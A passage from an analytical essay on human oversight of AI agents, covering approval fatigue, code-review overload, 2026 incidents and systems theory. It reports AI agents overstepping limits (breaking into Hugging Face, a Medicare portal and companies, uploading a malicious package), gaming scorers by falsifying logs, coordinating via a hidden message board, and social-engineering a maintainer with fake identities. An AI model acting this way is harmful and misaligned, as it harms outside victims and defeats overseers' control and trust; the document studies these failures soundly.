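On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same plans. The published data cover only Claude Code, so they do not show how well people or the classifier judge actions in the other apps. In Claude Code, the user still reviews some actions, because the program goes back to asking for manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The user must then judge the cases in which the agent keeps running into limits, after seeing few of the ordinary ones. Bainbridge described operators of automated plants in a similar position.

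### Checking an agent's finished work

People overlook errors even when checking is their only job, so fatigue cannot explain every miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays a record of its steps with screenshots.

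In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and made one up. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right figure. In another task, one participant knowingly left an error uncorrected. The participant had asked for all of a site's tuna appetisers, saw that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that this was probably good enough.

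The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A developer who reads a tidy account of a coding agent's work can make the same mistake, because an agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible.

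For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the evidence, and compared it with the original display. Each participant judged four answers with each display and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77%) with the new display, compared with 35 (73%) with the original.

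The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new, clearer display, down from 271 with the old one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

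The third study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers prepared the highlights and checklists by hand, so a finished product might do better or worse. Participants detected only 54% of the errors even under favourable conditions. They knew that an answer might be wrong, half of the answers were wrong, and they could search the web to check.

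### When more approvals make things worse

If attention runs out, an extra prompt can do harm by using up attention that a later one needs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. It is a simulation and not a test on people. An automated guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. Turan assumes that after ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

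r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she tires. If C is 25, she is 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews, 60% reliable after 45, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. A higher threshold for sending actions to the reviewer leads to more mistakes by the guard and fewer by the reviewer. In the simulation, the safest setting never sent the reviewer every action.

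| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this shape follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody fitted the curve to data from real reviewers, and it unrealistically assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs. Turan also labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, which is an unusually high share. In ordinary use, where dangerous actions are rare, the best share of actions to send to a reviewer could be much smaller than 64%.

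Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of the principle without the assumed curve. Suppose a dangerous command late in a long queue has a 5% chance of refusal, while in a short queue it has a 17% chance. If a guard shortens the queue but drops some dangerous commands along the way, the shorter queue is still safer as long as

share of dangerous commands kept × 17% > 5%

The guard needs to keep only about 29% of the dangerous commands for the person to stop as many as in the long queue. If it keeps 80%, the person stops 13.6% of all the dangerous commands (0.8 × 17%), nearly three times as many as in the long queue. Even so, 86% still get through when attention is this poor. This calculation assumes that fatigue caused the difference between the testers' early and late results, which the experiment did not establish.

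Deciding which actions to send to a human reviewer is also difficult. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

### More code than people can read

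People are supposed to review an agent's finished code as well as approve its individual commands. The code usually becomes a pull request, a bundle of changes that a colleague is supposed to check before it is merged into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

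The company reached the target by April 2026, when it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

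People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number that no colleague had read grew roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the lost review had caught few problems, or the automated reviewers replaced it adequately. But these measures miss slow damage to the code and rare, serious failures, which matter most for loss of control. AI-written pull requests also received slightly more human comments than others of similar size after the target was set, so reviewers were not simply approving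 them without scrutiny.

Findings from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools may not apply elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. The rate of human review was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use than for others. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor the same weight, so it may reflect a few people who submit a lot of code that nobody else reads.

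*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI reviewers because they are already overloaded. Developers then also have to read the AI's comments, and 89% reported checking whether such comments were valid.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

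In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that some of the damage from overseeing agents lasts, unlike tiredness, which passes after a break. They sum up the claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about unused skills to critical thinking, since a person who delegates work to an agent gets less practice at gathering evidence and doubting a conclusion.

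Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can weaken human checking. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. If a tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that as success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next user less likely to look closely, and that user's approvals also go into training. This can happen without any developer intending it if developers optimise for approval and users sometimes approve plans that are wrong.

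The evidence is much better for short-term effects than for lasting ones. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of people who used AI for tasks other than overseeing agents, such as an experiment that measured brain activity during essay writing. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that unaided skill can fall after automation arrives, but other changes could have contributed to the drop. A 28-month study of developers by He and colleagues recorded how much people reviewed, but not how well they could spot errors. The feedback loop is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". To demonstrate it, researchers would have to show that training on approvals changed an agent's style and that the new style made people miss more errors.

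Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise when a plan is already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often may have been adapting.

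Others hold that better explanations, records and tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations only help people who can assess them critically, an ability that heavy use of AI weakens. They add that no screen design can fix long shifts or ensure that the work goes to someone competent to judge it. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which used a clearer display, supports their caution.

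The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers succeed in making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes progress nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences cannot produce that progress if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers to correct ones. Poor checking will do little harm if agents' errors become rare and mild enough, but if the errors remain severe, their rarity will give reviewers less practice at catching them and less reason to expect the next one.

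## Who stopped the AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test attacked or broke into outsiders' computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the tests. No one had to approve the agents' actions. In the largest incident, the victim cut the agents off before their developer knew an attack was under way.

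In three of the four incidents, the agents were taking hacking tests. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work to find out how much the models could do. Agents that customers use have more safeguards, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would behave like this, but better evidence of how quickly people notice and stop an agent that does.

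### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report traces the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets shared by other developers, back to May. OpenAI had isolated many of its test agents from the internet and from one another, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents began leaving notes for one another on that service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

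On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The on-call staff worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents continued until the service broke down late on 4 July. After a second alarm on 5 July, responders discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its importance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

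METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines.

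Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI had intervened, because nobody there knew about the attack. Many of the agents' runs had already stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, though it did not know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

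OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then blocked the test completely. It reported the main model's whole family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

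The response on 19 July took about five and a half hours. That would have been fast enough to prevent the deepest access on 11 July if someone had received an alarm at once, but the alarm came eight days later. Some harm happened too quickly even for that response. Agents posted Hugging Face's internal passwords to the message board 26 minutes after the first leak of its data. Hugging Face could replace the passwords, but it couldn't undo the copying of its private code, of which the agents downloaded four collections.

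This timeline of alarms and decisions comes from OpenAI's own account. The investigation by two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Still, the company had little reason to invent such an unflattering record. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the record as a failure to notice or act on several warning signs.

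OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a tool had already alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. It may matter more that, for the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, the activity continued when staff were unsure.

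### Breaches that nobody noticed

The Australian incident began before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

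OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions" of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

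Nobody interrupted the OpenAI agent, which had presumably finished its research long before anyone knew what it had done. The only barriers it met were in software. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes blocks that told the agent "no" and says it found a way around them. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But a more harmful breach could have gone unnoticed for just as long, since neither OpenAI nor the agency was watching for one.

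Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking old records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the breaches.

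In all three incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the connection open. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library for programmers. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour before PyPI's automatic security system removed it. A third model, for internal research, broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

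Software limited one incident, and the model itself ended another. Anthropic notes that the model that stopped was the newest of the three, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. It classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the false instructions about internet access, but it is harder to apply to Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real target.

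The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random, and overlooked nothing, would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so spot checks are a poor way to find something this rare.

### The code that a maintainer refused

AISI detected its incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do there. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

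The agent's actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading its records within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm.

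Three days is still a long time for an agent to act without authorisation on the open internet. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have detected it sooner. The test also began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

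Meanwhile, one of the project's maintainers had refused the malicious code. The agent had submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer had to approve before it could become part of the software. To get that approval, the agent researched the maintainers and invented several people to vouch for its work. According to The Record, it also posted endorsements from accounts it controlled and emailed the developers under false names.

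AISI credits both this maintainer and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, identifies Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent then tried to hide the evidence and to discredit him from a false account.

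The accounts are consistent if the student recognised the danger and the maintainer had the authority to act on it. Together, the two would then have met all five conditions for stopping the code. They also had time, because the code could not enter the project while they were looking at it. Neither worked for AISI or knew that they were overseeing a test.

The maintainer's refusal did not stop the agent, which considered continuing under a new identity. AISI's staff stopped it by shutting down the runs. The maintainer was in the loop for one harmful step, and AISI was on the loop for everything else. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a dependable technical barrier.

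### A missing person or a failed one?

| Incident | First unauthorised act | When the testers noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July (internet); 11 July (break-in) | 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Many runs stopped on 12 July, cause unknown; Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | No known intervention |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | 23 July | One model stopped itself; PyPI removed the package; no known intervention in the other four runs |
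| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | A maintainer refused the code; AISI ended all runs |

In most of these incidents, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, no person had to approve the agents' steps. Critics of human oversight would therefore be mistaken to cite them as proof that a human in the loop does not work. They show what can happen without such a person, but not how often that person would have failed.

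These incidents don't prove that human approval would have worked, either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 8 July. Its staff could not have approved every step, and anyone who tried would soon have suffered from approval fatigue. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it re-examined, but the company calls these experiments preliminary. Even if the result holds, the reviewer refers some actions to a user, who may approve them without checking.

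Human oversight also failed in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the agents' activity on 27 June and understood much of it. They were on the loop and could have recommended stopping the test, but they chose not to intervene. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test can look as if it is just doing the test, though, and the danger is much clearer in hindsight.

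Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, fixed the faults it had found and restarted within two days, but the agents then used a different weakness. Some of them came from a model that had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised collaboration. A longer stop would have helped only if someone had used the time to discover this. Knowing about the message board might have prompted them to investigate, but the people who made the decision did not know it existed.

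The maintainer's refusal is the clearest success for a human in the loop, and it supports the weak claim that having one reduces risk. But it is a single case, and it depended on a student who had no duty to look. A similar change would have been more likely to get through at the software company where unread pull requests grew ninefold.

### Agents that work on the reviewer

The agent in AISI's test tried to change the reviewer's judgement, which most discussions of human oversight assume is independent of the system under review. Its false identities gave the maintainer the impression that other developers had looked at the code and approved it. AISI says it had never before seen an agent aim social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security, at real people. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI is not certain when the agent understood that those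 people were real.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more important for oversight because it shows that AI systems can change what people do as well as the opinions they report.

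Unlike someone deciding whether to donate, a code reviewer can test the code and ignore whatever its author says. When the student examined the code itself, the endorsements no longer mattered. Persuasion is more dangerous when the reviewer cannot check the work, or has no time to, and must rely on the agent's explanation.

An agent can also mislead people without trying to. In the attack on Hugging Face, at least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined had shown clear interest in falsifying them, and about 7% of the records contained commands that differed from those the agent had run. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. But a person reading such a record would see the same false command as the scorer.

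The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, the records would have taken one person reading 240 words a minute roughly 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

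METR found that this model often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen passwords to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. People who rely on AI to monitor AI can therefore get a milder account of events than the records support, even if no system intends to deceive them.

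### Stopping a whole programme

Companies can also exercise oversight by halting every test or training run of a certain kind. Anthropic did this on the first day of its review, about three months after its first breach. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company also halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

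OpenAI first stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It did so on 25 July, four weeks after the alarm that had not prompted its on-call staff to stop the test. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

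On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said that it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models with software tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes the wider pause to the chatbot incident. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI widened the pause within five days if the chatbot incident was the trigger, but took weeks or months if it was responding to the website probing.

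OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This puts the burden of proof on restarting, the reverse of what happened on 27 June. But the company still decides for itself when it is confident enough, and it had also restarted its tests on 7 July believing it had dealt with the problem.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A release decision is like the approval prompt for deleting a folder, because neither action goes ahead until someone approves it.

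A decision about whether to release a model can't control what the model does inside the company beforehand. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have had to decide whether it was safe enough for the public.

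## Why do complex systems defeat the intentions of their designers?

In early July, OpenAI's engineers fixed the weaknesses that its test agents had been using, and within days the agents reached the internet by another route. Systems theorists say that such a system "resists" an intervention, without implying that it wants anything. For example, if someone opens a window to cool a heated room, the thermostat turns up the heating and the room stays almost as warm.

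A thermostat works by feedback: the result of one action influences the next. Delay can undo an intervention, because a late correction may push a system further from its target. People and programs inside a system may also adapt to a new rule in ways that cancel its effect.

Approval prompts could produce this kind of resistance. Suppose users leave the prompts on in 75 of every 100 coding sessions, roughly the share Anthropic reported, and the company doubles the number of prompts per session to get more human checking. If the extra interruptions lead users to leave the prompts on in only 35 of every 100 sessions, they will answer fewer prompts in total (35 × 2 = 70, compared with 75). The company will then get less human checking, even though each user made a reasonable choice.

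### From Merton to "Systemantics"

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave several reasons why actions have effects that nobody expected. People may know too little, or assume that what worked last time will work again. They may want one result so badly that they ignore the others, or hold values that require them to act whatever the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example is Marx's forecast that the working class would become steadily poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

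Most of Merton's explanations concern the person who acts, so better knowledge or judgement would remove much of the trouble. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT who founded system dynamics (the simulation of feedback in organisations and societies), was less hopeful. In *The Next Great Frontier* he argues that people usually understand the reasons for their own local decisions but often misjudge the combined effects of those decisions.

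Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, used a simulated city to test four common remedies for urban decline: creating jobs, training workers, giving the city money and building cheap housing. In the model, each was ineffective or harmful. Cheap housing took up land that businesses could have used and attracted more people who needed work. As a result, more residents competed for fewer jobs, even though the officials, builders and families had all acted sensibly.

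These results describe a model, as an editor's note pointed out when Reason magazine reprinted the article as *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*. Forrester assumed an unlimited supply of outsiders who moved into the city whenever it became more attractive. The results depend heavily on that assumption, because it ensures that newcomers use up most improvements. He nevertheless drew the broad conclusion that corrective programmes would keep disappointing people until they understood social systems much better.

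Later system dynamicists called this problem policy resistance. In *Business Dynamics* (2000), John Sterman of MIT uses the term for cases where a system's response delays, weakens or defeats an intervention. He argues that "side effects" are simply effects that people left out of their picture of the system.

Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, gives the example of Romania, where the government banned most abortions in 1966 to increase the population. Meadows says the birth rate tripled, which may be true of the peak months, but the annual rate nearly doubled, from 14.3 births per 1,000 people in 1966 to 27.4 in 1967. Contraceptives were hard to get, so many women then had illegal abortions, and by the early 1980s the birth rate had fallen back to about its 1966 level. Many women died from these abortions, and parents left many unwanted children in orphanages. After the revolution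 of December 1989, the new government lifted the ban, and pregnancy-related deaths fell by about half within a year.

The families each wanted a certain number of children and tried to get back to that number when the law pushed them above it. They were not trying to defeat a population policy, and most had no contact with one another. In Meadows's analysis, policy resistance arises when the people in a system have different goals for the same thing, and when one side pushes harder, the others push back harder.

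Her remedy is to find a goal that everyone shares. Sweden also wanted more births in the 1930s, but it tried to make sure that children were wanted and cared for. According to Shortform's *Policy Resistance*, a summary of her book, Sweden made contraception widely available, improved health care and made divorce easier. The contrast is persuasive evidence that Sweden's approach harmed people less, but it doesn't show that the approach was better at raising the birth rate, which has gone up and down several times since.

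John Gall, a paediatrician, turned such stories into maxims in *Systemantics*, a partly humorous book he first self-published in the 1970s. One maxim is "The system always kicks back". Another, now called Gall's law, is that a complex system that works has always evolved from a simple one that worked.

Gall's example of a system "kicking back" is Egypt's Aswan High Dam. The dam trapped the silt that had fertilised the fields along the Nile, so Egypt built fertiliser factories, and according to Gall the dam had to run at full capacity just to power them. But at its peak the dam supplied about half of Egypt's electricity, and it also protected the country from floods and droughts. Gall chose his examples for a book about failures, so they can't show how common failures are. His law is sensible advice for system builders, but it would be hard to refute because almost every complex system has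 a simpler ancestor.

### Too few responses

W. Ross Ashby proved a limit on control that does not depend on anyone's motives. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) measures variety by the number of possibilities an observer can tell apart. A disturbance is anything that could push the system away from the desired result, and a regulator is whatever responds to it. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum for the number of different outcomes that remain after the regulator responds.

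The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's summary of his argument, "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a regulator has 4 responses to 64 kinds of disturbance. At least one response must serve 16 or more of them. Ashby assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes, so those disturbances produce at least 16 outcomes. The regulator would need 64 responses to hold the result to a single outcome.

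Engineers often count variety in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. The 64 disturbances are 6 bits, the 4 responses are 2, and at least 4 bits (16 outcomes) remain. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, from the Principia Cybernetica website, adds a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any active response, as insulation does in a house:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the variety of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, respectively, and K is the variety that buffering removes, all in bits. One bit of buffering would reduce the minimum number of outcomes from 16 to 8.

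*Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) connects the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem in information theory about how much error a correction channel can remove. A developer's yes or no to a prompt from the agent carries at most one bit. If she says yes 97% of the time, as Claude Code's users do on average, each answer carries about 0.19 bits, so her answers have little influence on most of what the agent does.

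A developer who can only approve or refuse an agent's commands can still block any number of dangerous ones, provided she can tell which to refuse. By Ashby's reasoning, two responses to a thousand possible commands would leave at least 500 outcomes. But that assumes the same response to different commands produces different outcomes, and every refusal has the same outcome, which is that the command does not run. For preventing harm, her difficulty is therefore recognising dangerous commands, and having only two responses matters much less.

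The law is more restrictive when there is no safe way to stop. The pilots of a 737 MAX couldn't halt the aircraft in mid-air, and different faults required different actions. The law is also more restrictive for a developer who wants her agent to produce good results as well as avoid disasters, because if she refused every command, no work would get done.

The law also sets only a minimum, because a regulator with 64 responses still has to detect each disturbance and choose the right response in time. But 16 remaining outcomes may be acceptable if all are harmless. Designers can also change the numbers without giving the person more responses.

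| Change | Disturbances that differ in effect | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| A filter blocks 48 of the disturbances | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| The disturbances fall into 8 groups, and those in a group have the same effect | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| An automatic controller adds 16 responses that combine with the person's 4 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

For a coding agent, a sandbox with no internet access is a filter of this kind, because it removes a whole class of actions before anyone has to judge them. Grouping actions is riskier, because under Ashby's arithmetic it works only when the members of a group behave alike. An allowlist that covers every test script, for example, also lets through one that empties a folder.

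Nobody has a complete list of what a capable agent might do. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's book, notes that he discusses systems too large to specify fully, which people must regulate without ever knowing them completely. Limits on what such a system can do are especially useful, because a designer can cut off an agent's internet access without listing everything it might do online.

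### Does a supervisor need a model of the system?

Roger Conant and Ashby titled a 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Taken literally, the title would be a strong argument against letting people supervise AI they don't understand. Some writers still accept something close to that literal reading. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the theorem as evidence for machine consciousness but grants that regulation requires an internal model, and says that even a thermostat has one in the relevant sense.

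Conant and Ashby proved the narrower claim that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system it regulates, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem. A regulator counts as best if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. A homomorphic image is a simplified copy that may merge several states of the system into one. A thermostat, for example, treats every temperature below its setting as the same state, "heat".

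Suppose that at 26 degrees a fan and an open window would cool a room in exactly the same way. One controller always turns on the fan, and another tosses a coin to choose between the fan and the window. They regulate the room equally well, but the second controller's action doesn't depend only on the temperature, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is not a model of the room. Conant and Ashby exclude it as unnecessarily complex. Their theorem therefore covers only some good regulators, despite their paper's title, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. John Baez and John Wentworth had noted this earlier in blog posts.

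The original proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that fixed rules determine what follows. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the proof's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that does not need full knowledge. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from what it senses. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and the model is part of the observer's interpretation rather than something found inside the agent.

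Neither theorem proves that a person must understand an AI agent to keep it safe. If a developer refuses every command, an observer only has to assume she believes any command might be dangerous. Letting useful commands through takes more understanding, but the theorems don't establish how much. The experience of the pilots who never realised that their aircraft had stalled is much better evidence that understanding matters.

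### Correcting too late

A person may understand a system and have enough responses, yet still make things worse if her information is old. Suppose a controller measures an error at each step and removes 1.5 times that error. This is too much, so the error changes sign, but it also halves each time. Now suppose that the same controller acts on the error from one step earlier:

new error = present error − 1.5 × previous error

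| Step | Controller acts on the present error | Controller acts on the previous error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1, after an earlier 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
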